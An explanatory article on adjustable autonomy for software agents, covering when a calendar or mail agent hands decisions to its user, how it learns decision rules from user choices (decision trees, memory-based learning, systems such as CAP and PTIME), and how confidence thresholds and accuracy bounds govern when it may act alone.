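# Uncertainty-based adjustable autonomy: handing over uncertain decisions and learning rules from what people decide

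## What is adjustable autonomy, and where does uncertainty come in?

Adjustable autonomy means that an agent's freedom to make decisions on its own changes with the situation. An agent here is a program or robot that acts on behalf of a user. The agent makes some decisions itself and passes others to the user. Passing on a decision is called a handover or, in the older literature, a transfer of control.

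Suppose a calendar agent's user has a meeting with five colleagues at 3 p.m., but at 2:55 the user's phone is still in a building across campus. The agent can delay the meeting by fifteen minutes, leave it as scheduled, or ask the user. If it does nothing and the user is late, five people have to wait. If it delays the meeting and the user would have arrived on time, it disrupts five people's schedules unnecessarily. The user could answer quickly if asked, but may be in a conversation and not want to be interrupted.

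In uncertainty-based adjustable autonomy, the agent hands a decision to the user when it is too unsure what the user would choose. It records the user's answers, learns rules from them, and gradually takes over the kinds of decisions it can now predict well.

### Origin and definition

An early definition comes from spaceflight. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) defined adjustable autonomy as a system's capacity to move among many levels of autonomy while it operates. The user, another system or the system itself may make the change. A rover that can act on an order to look for layering in a rock has more autonomy than one that must be told to drive ten meters straight ahead. A rover also has more autonomy if it can run without help for a year rather than a day, or if it may override a harmful command.

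They reasoned that crew time on Mars would be scarce, and that a radio signal to Earth and back can take 40 minutes, which is too long for steering a rover from Earth on a lengthy mission. Making the rover fully autonomous would mean spending much of the engineering effort on situations it would probably never meet, so a system that can call a person for help is simpler to design.

Work on office assistants narrowed the definition to single decisions, whereas the Mars work mostly dealt with the level of autonomy of a whole machine. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes adjustable autonomy as the strategies an agent uses to choose whether it, a human user or another agent makes a decision at a key moment. This is the definition that matters for an agent that learns when to ask.

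The late-for-a-meeting case comes from *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), which describes how it arose in the Electric Elves, an office system at the University of Southern California. The paper defines any such problem by six items: an agent, a joint activity, the agent's role in it, the constraints that tie this role to other people's roles, a decision, and those who could make that decision. For the calendar agent, the activity is the meeting, and the role is to get its user there at the scheduled time. The constraint is that everyone attends at once. The decision is whether the user will make the meeting, and either the agent or the user could decide.

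### Two aims that conflict

The user often knows more than the agent, so an agent that cared only about good decisions would ask all the time. But questions take time and break concentration, and the user may not answer. Scerri and colleagues treat the balance between these two aims, good decisions and few interruptions, as the core difficulty of the field. (Teams add a third aim, which is to keep everyone coordinated while a decision is pending.)

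How much a question disrupts someone depends a good deal on when it comes. Miyata and Norman argued in 1986 that people find interruptions less disruptive in some phases of a task than in others, and according to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, two later studies confirmed this. The survey also describes a partial remedy called "bounded deferral", in which the system holds a message while the user is busy, up to a maximum time the user has set, then delivers it regardless. This helps the calendar agent only a little, because a question about a 3 p.m. meeting has lost most of its value by 3:15.

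An agent usually cannot observe directly how busy its user is, so Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, calculate the expected cost of an alert. They assign a cost to the alert for each state of attention the user might be in, weight each cost by the probability of that state given the evidence, and add up the results. Suppose a question costs 1 point if the user is reading email and 9 points if the user is talking to a client. If the two are equally likely, the expected cost of asking is 5 points.

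A few more terms are needed to say how well an agent manages the balance:

- **Confidence** is the agent's estimate of the probability that its proposed decision is the one the user would make or approve. "80% confident that the user wants a delay" is a statement of this kind.
- **Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the agent is well calibrated, then of all the decisions to which it gives 90% confidence, 90% are right.
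- **Coverage** is the share of all decisions that the agent takes itself. An agent that handles 120 of 200 late-meeting decisions alone has a coverage of 60%.
- **Expected utility** is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability and summed.

A perfectly calibrated agent may still be unable to tell easy cases from hard ones. For example, if the user delays 60% of meetings, an agent that reports 60% confidence in a delay every time is perfectly calibrated. Coverage can also mislead, since an agent that never asks the user scores 100%. A useful agent has high coverage and is still right about the decisions it keeps.

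### Four grounds for a handover

Scerri and colleagues distinguish four grounds on which earlier systems handed decisions to people.

The most general is expected utility, which they credit to Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel. The agent hands over a decision if doing so has a higher expected utility than deciding alone. Suppose that, compared with leaving the meeting where it is, a delay the user wants is worth 10 points and an unwanted one is worth −20. At 80% confidence, delaying without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If the agent asks, and the user answers promptly and correctly, the agent gets 10 points in the 80% of cases where a delay is right and loses nothing in the rest, which gives an expected 8 points minus the interruption cost. With the expected interruption cost of 5 from above, asking is worth 3, so the agent should act alone. If the agent then detects that the user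 is only reading email, the interruption cost falls to 1 and asking is worth 7, so the agent should ask, even though its confidence is still 80%.

An agent can also hand over a decision simply because its uncertainty passes some limit, whatever the stakes and however busy the user is. Scerri and colleagues credit this rule to a 1999 workshop paper on maintenance robots by James Gunderson and Worthy Martin.

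Possible serious harm can justify a handover even when the agent is nearly sure. Suppose the calendar agent is 97% confident that its user would cancel an interview with a job candidate. If a correct cancellation gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 1,000, cancelling without asking the user has an expected utility of about −20. Scerri and colleagues give this reason for handovers and cite the Mars work of Dorais and colleagues. In one of that paper's examples, however, the software prevents harm by the person. While a crew member drives the rover, its software should stop the driver from accidentally overturning it or draining the batteries.

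Finally, the agent may lack the capability to decide at all. This case comes from Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), who describe *TRAINS-95*, a prototype that helped a manager solve routing problems in a simple transport setting. They were interested in problems that a person and a computer could solve only by working closely together. The calendar agent meets this limit if the five colleagues reply that they would like to start without the user and vote on the budget, because no amount of data about past delays equips it to answer.

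These grounds overlap. Scerri and colleagues compute the expected quality of a decision by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its utility and adding the results. This accounts for both doubt and harm, and an agent without the relevant capability gets a low score. In principle, expected utility therefore covers the other three grounds. Using uncertainty alone is attractive because it requires much less information. An agent can estimate its confidence from its own records, but a person has to specify how bad a wrong delay or an interruption would be, and most users have never thought about either as a number.

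### What Gunderson and Martin simulated

The credit to Gunderson and Martin needs some qualification, because Hexmoor and Desiano (1999) summarise the paper rather differently in *Autonomy control software*, a report on the workshop. In their account, it separates three sources of uncertainty: faulty sensors, outside events, and "operators" (the planning term for the actions a robot can take). Gunderson and Martin expressed each as a probability between 0 and 1 and used simulation data to show that each is separately and directly related to the robot's success in carrying out a plan. They linked the level of autonomy an agent can support to its inability to meet its goals without outside resources.

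That claim is about how much independence a robot can sustain. A rule for handing over individual decisions is a further step, but a natural one, because a robot that often fails on its own will often need a person's help.

The journal article that followed, *The effects of uncertainty on plan success in a simulated maintenance robot* (Gunderson and Martin, 2000), covers sensor errors, outside events, and failures of movement and of the gripper. Even low levels of uncertainty significantly reduced the simulated repair robot's success in reaching its goals. One reason to expect this is that small risks accumulate over a long plan. A plan of 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only about 37% of the time. Gunderson and Martin also found that repeated attempts improved success rates significantly.

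That last result is perhaps the most interesting for adjustable autonomy, because it shows a response to uncertainty that involves no person. If the gripper slips, the robot can grip again, but when the calendar agent is unsure what its user wants, sending the delay notice a second time does not make it the right choice.

### The loop, once through

The learning loop addresses uncertainty about the user's wishes. Suppose the calendar agent has records of ten similar situations, and the user chose to delay in eight of them. The agent acts alone only when it is at least 90% confident.

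1. **Observe the situation.** The agent notes the features it can detect: five minutes to go, a weekly team meeting, five other attendees, the user's phone across campus.
2. **Predict the user's choice.** Its records of similar cases point to a delay of fifteen minutes.
3. **Estimate confidence.** Eight of ten similar cases ended in a delay. If the agent uses the plain share as its estimate, its confidence is 80%.
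4. **Act or hand over.** Since 80% is below 90%, the agent sends the user a question and proposes the delay.
5. **Record the user's decision.** The user agrees to the delay. The agent stores this answer together with the features from the first step.
6. **Relearn.** The tally is now nine of eleven, or 82%. If the next nine cases also end in a delay, it reaches 18 of 20, which is 90%, and from then on the agent delays such meetings without asking.

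This procedure has two weaknesses. First, twenty cases are weak evidence, because a user who prefers a delay only three times in four would produce a record at least this good about 9% of the time. Second, once the agent acts alone, the fifth step produces a new answer only if the user objects. New records then come mostly from cases where the agent was unsure, and an outdated rule can last a long time because nobody is asked about it.

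### Uncertain about what?

A confidence of 80% can hide quite different kinds of ignorance.

The agent may be unsure about the state of the world. For example, the user may always want a delay when running late, but there is a 20% chance that the phone is across campus without its owner. Better sensing could resolve this, possibly without interrupting anyone. *Integrating Uncertainty into Planners for Multi-Tier Autonomous Agent Architectures* works through many such cases with imaginary robot waiters in a pub. A wet glass slips from the gripper, or departing customers carry their empties over to the dartboard, so the robot's plan to clear the table no longer matches where the glasses are. The proposed remedy resembles the learning loop, but it keeps records of actions. The robot counts how often each action has been tried and how often it worked, and the planner gives priority to the reliable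 ones.

The agent may instead be unsure what the user wants. For example, the user is certainly late, but in two of ten such cases preferred to let the others start. The confidence is again 80%, but this time only the user's answers can raise it, not a location sensor. Scerri and colleagues report that their office agents had both problems, with considerable uncertainty about the user's intentions and even about the user's location. If the user wants a delay only when late, the two probabilities multiply, so a 90% chance that the user is late and a 70% chance that a late user wants a delay give a confidence of 63%.

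An agent has the most difficulty recognizing uncertainty about whether its own model applies. Suppose the user moves to a sales job and the 3 p.m. meeting is now with a client, but all twenty records come from weekly team meetings. This difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it now faces is called a distribution shift, and it may not lower the agent's confidence at all. One of Gunderson's examples fits this description, although he classifies it as sensor uncertainty. The pub buys glossy new tables, and the robot, which treats shine as a sign of water, keeps drying a table that is already dry until the plan fails.

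Dorais and colleagues asked for a safeguard they call cognizant failure. The routines that stabilize a Mars base's temperature or gas levels work only under certain conditions, and each should detect when conditions are outside its range and alert a higher-level module. The same problem can arise just from running for a long time. Hexmoor and Desiano report that Paolo Petta and colleagues raised it at the same 1999 workshop, warning that the model designers give an agent may become grossly invalid.

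People can also misjudge the limits of an agent's competence. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2023) warns that a supervisor who overrates a robot can unknowingly push it past its limits. The paper cites earlier experiments in which robots reported their expected competence before a navigation task. These reports made operators' views of the robots more accurate and improved performance. The calendar agent in the loop above makes no such report and doesn't check whether a case is within its competence. Unless it records the type of meeting, it will count the client meeting as another weekly team meeting, arrive at 90%, and send the delay notice without asking.

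## How does an agent learn decision rules by watching a person decide?

An agent can learn by induction. It collects examples of the user's decisions, looks for regularities in them, and applies these to new cases. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, compare this with the two usual ways of building an assistant at the time. In one, users wrote the rules themselves, for instance to sort their mail into folders. They had to notice that a rule would help, state it in an abstract language, and revise it when their work changed. In the other, a specialist programmed in a large body of knowledge about the application and its users. This took a lot of work, and the assistant could not adapt to individual users.

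Maes and Kozierok name two requirements for learning. Users must behave repetitively, or there are no regularities to find. They must also differ from one another, because otherwise a specialist might do better by writing one set of rules for everybody. Calendar scheduling seems to meet both requirements fairly well.

### What a training example contains

A training example pairs a situation, described as a list of features and their values, with the choice the user made in it. Maes and Kozierok built a mail agent that recorded features such as a message's sender and recipient, the keywords in its subject line, and whether the user had read it. They chose these features by hand, which limits what such an agent can learn. If a user delays meetings whenever a child is ill, and no feature reflects the illness, the agent cannot learn that rule.

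Suppose the calendar agent has watched its user make ten decisions about meetings. "Attend" means that the user went to the meeting at its scheduled time.

| Cases | User out of the office | Time of day | Previous meeting running over | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Afternoon | No | Delay |
| 2 | Yes | Morning | No | Delay |
| 1 | No | Afternoon | Yes | Delay |
| 2 | No | Afternoon | No | Attend |
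| 3 | No | Morning | No | Attend |

### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of tests on features, in which every path ends in a prediction. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3, a widely used algorithm for growing one. ID3 starts with all the examples in one group and splits it by the feature that best separates the user's choices. It then splits each smaller group in the same way, stopping when all the examples in a group have the same choice or no useful feature remains.

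To measure how well a feature separates the choices, ID3 uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the cases are delays and a share *q* are attends, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*

A group with equal numbers of two kinds of choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and a group with only one kind has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a feature is the entropy before splitting on that feature minus the size-weighted average entropy of the resulting groups.

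The ten decisions have an entropy of 1 bit because five are delays and five are attends. Splitting them by whether the user is out of the office gives one group of four delays, with an entropy of 0, and another of one delay and five attends, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. The second group holds six of the ten cases, so the weighted average entropy is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits and the gain is about 0.61 bits. Splitting by time of day gives three delays and two attends in the afternoon, and two delays and three attends in the morning. Each group has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the gain is only about 0.03 bits.

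ID3 therefore tests first whether the user is out of the office. The four cases where the answer is yes need no further test. Among the other six, the one delay came when a previous meeting was running over, so a test for this separates them perfectly. (Over all ten cases the same feature has a gain of only 0.11 bits, which is why it doesn't come first.) Each path through the finished tree can then be read as a decision rule:

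- If the user is out of the office, delay.
- If the user is in the office and the previous meeting is running over, delay.
- If the user is in the office and the previous meeting is not running over, attend.

C4.5, Quinlan's later extension of ID3, can also handle numbers. It might find that the user's choices change when fewer than seven minutes remain. It also corrects a bias toward features with many values. If the agent recorded the exact date and time of each decision, all ten values would differ, and splitting by them would produce ten groups of one. The gain would be a full bit, but the resulting rules would never apply again. C4.5 divides the gain by the entropy of the split, which is 3.32 bits for ten equal groups and 0.97 bits for groups of four and six. The date and time then score 0.30, and being out of the office scores 0.63. The Electric Elves office agents later used C4.5 to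 learn.

### Rules that fit by accident

The second rule above comes from a single case. The user may usually delay when a meeting runs over, or that day may have been unusual. This is the main weakness of growing a tree from only a few decisions, and it gets worse with more features.

If a feature unrelated to the user's choice is true in exactly four of the ten cases, the chance that the user made the same choice in all four is about 5%. With 30 independent features of this kind, the chance that this happens for at least one is about 77%. Such a feature would look as informative as being out of the office, and ID3 could not distinguish between the two using only these ten cases.

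One remedy is pruning, which removes conditions that a rule doesn't need. In the second rule, dropping "the user is in the office" leaves "if the previous meeting is running over, delay", which still fits its one case and applies more widely. In the third rule, dropping the condition about the previous meeting would lower the accuracy from five out of five to five out of six. That condition should stay based on the ten cases alone, though it might turn out to make no difference once there are new cases.

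In a decision tree, every case follows exactly one path. Once the agent prunes the rules drawn from the tree, two of them may apply to the same situation and contradict each other, so the agent needs some way to decide which takes precedence.

### CAP, the calendar apprentice

*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes an agent that learned this way from real users. The agent, CAP (Calendar Apprentice), suggested details of a new meeting, such as its location, duration and day of the week. The user could accept the suggestion or enter something else, and either way CAP gained a training example. Because the user was entering the meeting anyway, these examples required almost no extra effort.

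From June 1991, a secretary used CAP to manage a faculty member's calendar. CAP therefore learned the secretary's idea of what suited the faculty member. That may be good enough for room bookings, but an agent can't learn a preference that the person it watches doesn't know about.

CAP relearned its rules every night:

1. It took the latest 180 meetings in the calendar as its source of examples.
2. It used 120 of them for training, which left 60 that had played no part in forming the new rules.
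3. It grew decision trees from the training examples and turned each path into a rule.
4. It pruned conditions that did not help a rule predict.
5. It merged the new rules with those from earlier nights and ranked them all by track record.

The ranking deals with contradictions between rules. It also lets the agent keep a rule from an earlier night if the rule still predicts well, even when the latest tree doesn't contain it.

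An agent can update its decision tree without relearning it from scratch. *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (Utgoff, 1989) gives an algorithm that revises the existing tree as each new example arrives, yet produces the same tree that ID3 would have grown from all the examples together. This matters if an agent has to learn from every decision immediately. CAP had less need for it, because it could relearn overnight from only 120 examples.

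On average, CAP's suggestions agreed with the users' choices 47% of the time. Always suggesting the most common value would have matched them 24% of the time. Agreement ranged from 31% to 69%, depending on the user and on which detail of the meeting CAP was predicting.

CAP had clearly learned something about its users, since it was right about twice as often as the simple alternative. Some of its predictions were also harder than a choice between "delay" and "attend", because a meeting can start at many different times. Still, CAP was wrong more often than right. That is tolerable for a suggestion, which the user can overwrite in a few seconds, but an agent that booked meetings on this basis would be a nuisance. If it had to get three details right, each with an independent 47% chance, it would get all three right only about one time in ten. CAP was considerably more accurate on decisions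 where its rules had good records, so an agent that makes only those decisions itself has better prospects.

### Habits that change before the agent has learned them

CAP's accuracy dipped when the semester changed. A professor's weekly schedule changes with each new set of classes, so the old rules no longer match it. This is a distribution shift of the kind described earlier.

The learning window determines how long the damage lasts. If a user has ten meetings a week, the latest 180 meetings go back 18 weeks, which is longer than a typical American semester. Three weeks into a new semester, only 30 of the 180 come from it, and a random sample of 120 would include about 20 of those. Unless some feature distinguishes the old semester from the new one, the agent can't separate those 20 current examples from the 100 or so outdated ones. Half the window is current only after nine weeks.

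With a shorter window, the agent would adapt faster but learn less. If it kept only the latest 30 meetings, it would have forgotten the old semester after three weeks. But a kind of meeting that makes up a tenth of the calendar would then contribute just three examples, too few to support much of a rule. Keeping old rules alongside new ones, as CAP did, helps with habits that last, but an outdated rule with a good record takes a while to lose its place. For example, a rule that was right in 45 of 50 cases is still at 75% after ten failures in a row.

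According to Mitchell and colleagues, the most important condition for success is that the agent learns a habit faster than the habit changes. Suppose an agent needs 60 examples to predict well, and the user provides ten a week. If habits last 15 weeks, the agent spends six weeks learning and is useful for nine. If they last five weeks, they change before the agent has enough examples.

The condition applies to each kind of decision separately. In the same calendar, a kind of meeting held once a week provides only 15 examples in a semester. An agent might therefore become reliable on routine team meetings but never learn to handle job interviews. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent has too few decisions to watch.

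Users can shorten the wait by teaching the agent directly. In Maes and Kozierok's mail agent, a user could create an imaginary message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder. The agent stored this as an example that matched any message from that sender, so one such example could replace many observed ones. Maes and Kozierok left open how much weight it should have compared with real decisions.

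Their agents also learned from mistakes in a more targeted way. The calendar agent kept ratings of how important the user considered various colleagues and topics. After a wrong suggestion, it asked the user whether one of these ratings had caused the mistake, and adjusted the rating if so. The user had to answer an extra question, but a single correction could improve predictions about every later meeting with the same colleague.

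### Keeping the cases instead of the rules

An agent can also predict a user's choices without forming any rules. In memory-based learning, it stores every situation together with what the user did. When a new situation comes up, the agent finds the most similar stored cases and predicts from those. Maes and Kozierok used this method for their mail and calendar agents.

It is hard to define when two situations are similar. The agents measure the distance between two situations by comparing them feature by feature and adding up the weighted differences. They work out both the differences and the weights from the user's past choices. Two values of a feature are close if the user tends to make the same choices under both. A feature gets a large weight if its value in the new situation has been a good predictor of what the user does.

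They took the details from Stanfill and Waltz, who proposed memory-based reasoning in 1986. The difference between two values is the sum, over all possible choices, of the squared difference between how often the user made that choice with one value and with the other. In the ten decisions above, the user always delayed when out of the office, but when in the office delayed one sixth of the time and attended five sixths of the time. The difference between out and in is therefore (5/6)² + (5/6)² = 1.39. The user delayed 60% of the time in the afternoon and 40% in the morning, so the difference between those values is only 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

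The weight is the square root of the sum of the squared shares for the new situation's value. If the new meeting is in the afternoon and the user is out of the office, the weights are 1 for location and 0.72 for time of day. A stored case that differs only in location is then at a distance of 1.39, about 24 times as far away as one that differs only in time of day, which is at a distance of 0.06. Information gain gave a similar result for the two features, but here the agent has not built a tree.

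The agent then takes the closest few cases, for example five. Each adds to the score of the action the user took in it, and closer cases add more. For example, if each case adds one divided by its distance, two cases at a distance of 0.2 where the user chose to delay add 5 points each, and three at a distance of 0.6 where the user chose to attend add about 1.7 each. The agent predicts a delay by 10 points to 5, even though the user chose to attend in most of the five cases. It also calculates a confidence from these cases. It suggests the action if the confidence reaches one threshold, and acts alone if it reaches a higher one.

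Maes and Kozierok argue that this method could predict better than CAP's because it loses no information. A rule such as "if the user is out of the office, delay" discards everything else about the four cases it was learned from. An agent that keeps the cases can at least detect that a first meeting with a client is unlike any of them, provided it records who attends.

There is little direct evidence on whether rules or stored cases predict better. Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems, and all seven learned to make mostly correct predictions. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent and the agents to take longer to learn from them. CAP's 47% came from real users, so the two results are a poor basis for comparing the methods.

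The methods also give different kinds of explanation. A memory-based agent can justify a suggestion by showing earlier situations in which the user did the same thing and the features they share with the present one. Users can follow this without learning a special language. Rules are more useful for someone who wants to know in advance what the agent will do. A user can read a list of rules, notice that one is wrong, and delete it before it causes trouble. Stored cases offer no such list, because the policy exists only in how the agent compares them.

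For an agent that will eventually act alone, the ability to inspect its policy in advance seems the more valuable of the two, at least while the rules are few and short. But an agent can also combine rules with stored cases. Maes and Kozierok mention further work by Kozierok on adding both default and strict rules to a memory-based agent, and on using rules to replace many stored cases that all agree.

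Forgetting is simpler with stored cases. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the oldest case, which saves space and lets it follow changing habits. But old cases can still be relevant. If a user reschedules everything around the annual budget round, the agent will have deleted those cases by the following year.

### PTIME and the problem of proving that learning helps

CAP and the memory-based agents learned from single choices, while PTIME, a later calendar agent, learned from comparisons. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues designed it for meeting requests that no available time fully satisfies (*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, 2007). For example, if three people have no free 90 minutes together on Tuesday afternoon, one user may prefer a 60-minute meeting that afternoon, and another the full 90 minutes in the morning. PTIME showed the user several possible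 schedules and learned from the one they picked. Picking one schedule out of ten shows that the user prefers it to the other nine, so one decision provides nine comparisons.

PTIME scored each schedule on seven criteria, including duration, location and who could take part. A plain weighted sum of these scores would treat the criteria as independent, but Berry and colleagues found in interviews and earlier research that people trade them off against each other. They therefore added a term for each pair of criteria:

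F = Σ *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ min(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is how well the schedule satisfies criterion *i*, *a*ᵢ is that criterion's importance, and *a*ᵢⱼ describes how criteria *i* and *j* interact. Suppose one schedule scores 0.9 on duration and 0.1 on time of day, and another scores 0.5 on both. With equal importance and no interaction, they tie. If each criterion has an importance of 0.3 and their interaction is 0.4, the first schedule scores 0.34 and the second 0.50, because this user wants both criteria satisfied at once. Seven criteria require 28 coefficients, 7 for the criteria and 21 for the pairs.

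Because that is a lot to learn from a few meetings, PTIME began by asking users to sort the criteria by importance, and it combined their answers with the preferences it learned. The stated preferences counted most at first and were meant to count less as the agent saw more decisions. An agent that learns only by observation has nothing to offer at first, and asking users for their preferences avoids this problem.

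PTIME learned as intended in artificial tests with consistent feedback. Real users were satisfied with it, but Berry and colleagues could not show that users' stated preferences worked better than random ones, or that learning brought the agent closer to what users really wanted. The evaluation had few participants and little data, and an acceptable schedule was usually among the first three shown, which left little for learning to improve.

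Berry and colleagues suspect that some participants took the first acceptable schedule without looking for the best one. When users do this, any agent that learns from reactions to its own suggestions records its guess as their preference and becomes more confident in it. CAP's users could also accept a suggested value, so they may have done the same to some extent.

PTIME was part of CALO, a project funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that also led to the voice assistant Siri. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2017) describes and criticizes CALO's annual test, which was designed to isolate the effect of learning. An independent evaluator put the same questions to two versions of the system, one with everything it had learned and one with the learning removed. One question was to rank five possible times for a meeting.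 An arbitrator who could see everyone's calendars and preferences determined the correct ranking, and the evaluator scored each version from 0 to 4 by how closely its ranking matched the arbitrator's.

The scoring made it hard to see what learning had contributed. A ranking unrelated to the correct one still earned 2 of the 4 points. Questions with two possible answers were each asked in three variants, and a system that always gave the first answer had a 3 in 8 chance of getting exactly two right. It would then score 67%, above the target for the version that had learned. Faults elsewhere in the software could also lower the result, because a slow or unreliable assistant collected less data to learn from.

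In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, Yorke-Smith (2018) concludes that the project paid too little attention to whether people found the system useful and usable, and that some agents need testing in people's ordinary work. The CALO test collected its data in one week, in a dedicated room away from the participants' usual workplaces. By comparison, CAP would have needed more than four months to fill its learning window at ten meetings a week.

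## How sure must the agent be before it takes over a kind of decision?

CAP only made suggestions, but an agent that acts on its predictions needs a standard they must meet before it may act without asking.

### Turning past cases into a confidence

The memory-based agents of Maes and Kozierok compute a confidence from the same few stored cases that produced the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (*d*ₛ / *n*ₛ) / (*d*ₒ / *n*ₒ)) × *n* / *m*

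Here *m* is the number of closest cases the agent consults, for example five. The distance to the nearest case in which the user took the predicted action is *d*ₛ, and the distance to the nearest case with any other action is *d*ₒ. The agent drops any of the *m* cases beyond a maximum distance. Of the *n* cases left, *n*ₛ had the predicted action and *n*ₒ had a different one. The definition of *n*ₒ is loosely worded, but it presumably counts as 1 when no near case disagrees. Confidence is therefore high when the agreeing cases are closer and more numerous than the disagreeing ones, provided that enough cases are near.

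In the earlier example, two cases at a distance of 0.2 ended in a delay and three at 0.6 did not. If all five are within the maximum distance, the confidence in a delay is 1 − (0.2/2)/(0.6/3) = 0.5. If all five had ended in a delay, with the nearest at 0.2 and the nearest disagreeing case at 0.6, the confidence would be 1 − (0.2/5)/(0.6/1) = 0.93. A new agent that remembers only two cases, both delays, has no disagreeing case to compare them with, so the first factor counts as 1 and the second lowers the confidence to 2/5, or 0.4.

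The first factor depends only on relative distances, so it would stay the same if every stored case were ten times as far away. Only the maximum distance lets the agent detect that a first meeting with a client is unlike anything in memory, so the designer's choice of that maximum matters a lot.

The result is also a score rather than a probability, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.8. Someone has to compare the scores with what the user actually did to find out how often the agent is right at that score.

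### The tell-me and do-it thresholds

The agent compares its confidence in a suggestion with two thresholds. Above the tell-me threshold, it shows the suggestion to the user, who can accept or ignore it. Above the higher do-it threshold, it acts without asking and keeps a record of the action for the user to inspect. Below both thresholds, it leaves the decision to the user and shows its suggestion only on request.

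The user sets both thresholds, separately for each action. Accepting an invitation is easy to undo, so a user might let the agent do it at 0.7 but require 0.95 before it cancels anything. As *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes, a user could also let the agent act alone only if the meeting is at least a certain time away, which leaves time to notice a mistake.

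Few users will know offhand whether to set the do-it threshold at 0.7 or 0.8, since the right level depends on how bad errors and interruptions are for them. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of the agent's past right and wrong predictions, plotted by confidence. The user could then set the threshold above most of the errors.

Fleming and Cohen, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, point out a weakness in having the agent act only when it is confident enough. In their example, a user files all mail from David in one folder and all mail about the hockey pool in another, and David writes about the hockey pool. The two folders score 2.27 and 2.20. Because the scores are so close, the agent's confidence is very low and it does nothing, although a single answer from the user would settle where to file every later message of this kind.

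Fleming and Cohen's remedy is a third threshold, for bothering the user. The agent considers how close the scores are, how important the actions are, and how often it has recently interrupted the user. If the result reaches the threshold, it asks at once. Otherwise it puts the question in a box that the user can open when convenient. After the user answers, the agent proposes a general rule for the user to accept, edit or reject. Fleming and Cohen describe this design but report no trial of it.

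An agent can be confident about the right action without knowing whether the user wants it to act. Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, compared a confidence-threshold agent with one that also learned what kind of help each user wanted in each situation. For the test, they built 39 sets of calendar interactions from preferences that real users had stated in interviews. The threshold agent gave the expected kind of help 60% of the time, and the other agent 70%. The difference was clearest for frequent problems where the user wanted only a warning. The threshold agent had seen so many of these that it was highly confident, so it proposed or carried out a solution.

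### Seven agents with invented users

Kozierok and Maes also used the seven calendar agents mentioned earlier to test the confidence estimate. The simulated users were members of an invented research group, each with a regular schedule, preferred meeting times, and reasons to meet particular colleagues. Most of these details came from real people, and some were made up for variety. Kozierok and Maes then wrote a series of invitations and the reply each person would give. The agents tried to predict the replies from 32 features of the meeting and the user's calendar.

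The results leave out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random. After that, errors became much rarer. Confidence in the right predictions began to rise, while confidence in nearly all the wrong ones stayed low. A do-it threshold depends on this difference, which lets a user set the threshold so that most of the right predictions fall above it and almost all of the errors fall below.

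One agent learned its user's fairly complex preferences more easily than expected. The user disliked weekly meetings, so the agent received many separate but similar invitations and could work out which features mattered. The number of comparable cases seems to matter at least as much as the simplicity of the habit.

Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, and the test had other limits. The researchers who wrote the replies also chose the features, so the features were probably more likely to capture what the replies depended on. They set the example thresholds after graphing the results, but a user has to choose a threshold before seeing the predictions it will apply to. The agents also only made predictions, so the test could not show what happens once an agent acts alone and its user stops checking.

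### What CAP gained by answering less often

CAP ranked its rules by track record, so Mitchell and colleagues could measure with real users what happened when only the best rules made predictions.

For meeting location, the top rule covered 20 of the next 60 meetings (33%) and was right in 19 of those 20 (95%). All 52 rules together covered nearly all of the 60 meetings and were right in 67%, so the other 51 rules were right only about half the time on the meetings they added.

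The same trade-off appeared over the long run. For one user, accuracy rose from 52% to 79% as coverage fell from 99% to 32%. Per 100 meetings, CAP would make about 41 fewer wrong predictions (7 instead of 48) but also about 26 fewer correct ones (25 instead of 51).

These results are good evidence that a rule's past accuracy helps predict its future accuracy, but weaker evidence that CAP was ready to act alone. Even when CAP left two thirds of the meetings to the user, about one in five of its remaining predictions was wrong. The top location rule looked much more accurate, but 20 meetings are too few to establish 95% accuracy.

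### Why a short perfect record proves little

If a rule's true accuracy is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it is right *n* times in a row is *p*ⁿ. A rule that is right only 61% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting six out of six cases right. So after six correct decisions in six cases, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rule's accuracy is at least about 61%. In general, the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy after *n* successes in *n* trials is 0.05^(1/*n*).

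| Record so far | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 21 of 21 | 87% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Two of CAP's rules show the difference. One had been right in 6 of 6 cases and later scored 31 out of 38 (82%). The other had been right in 21 of 21 and later scored 56 out of 59 (95%). Both had started at 100% by plain share, but their lower bounds correctly ranked the second rule higher.

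The bound is deliberately cautious. A common best guess after *n* straight successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 88% for the first rule and 96% for the second, much closer to how they turned out. That estimate is fine for ranking suggestions, but when an agent is about to act unsupervised, it matters more how bad the rule could plausibly be.

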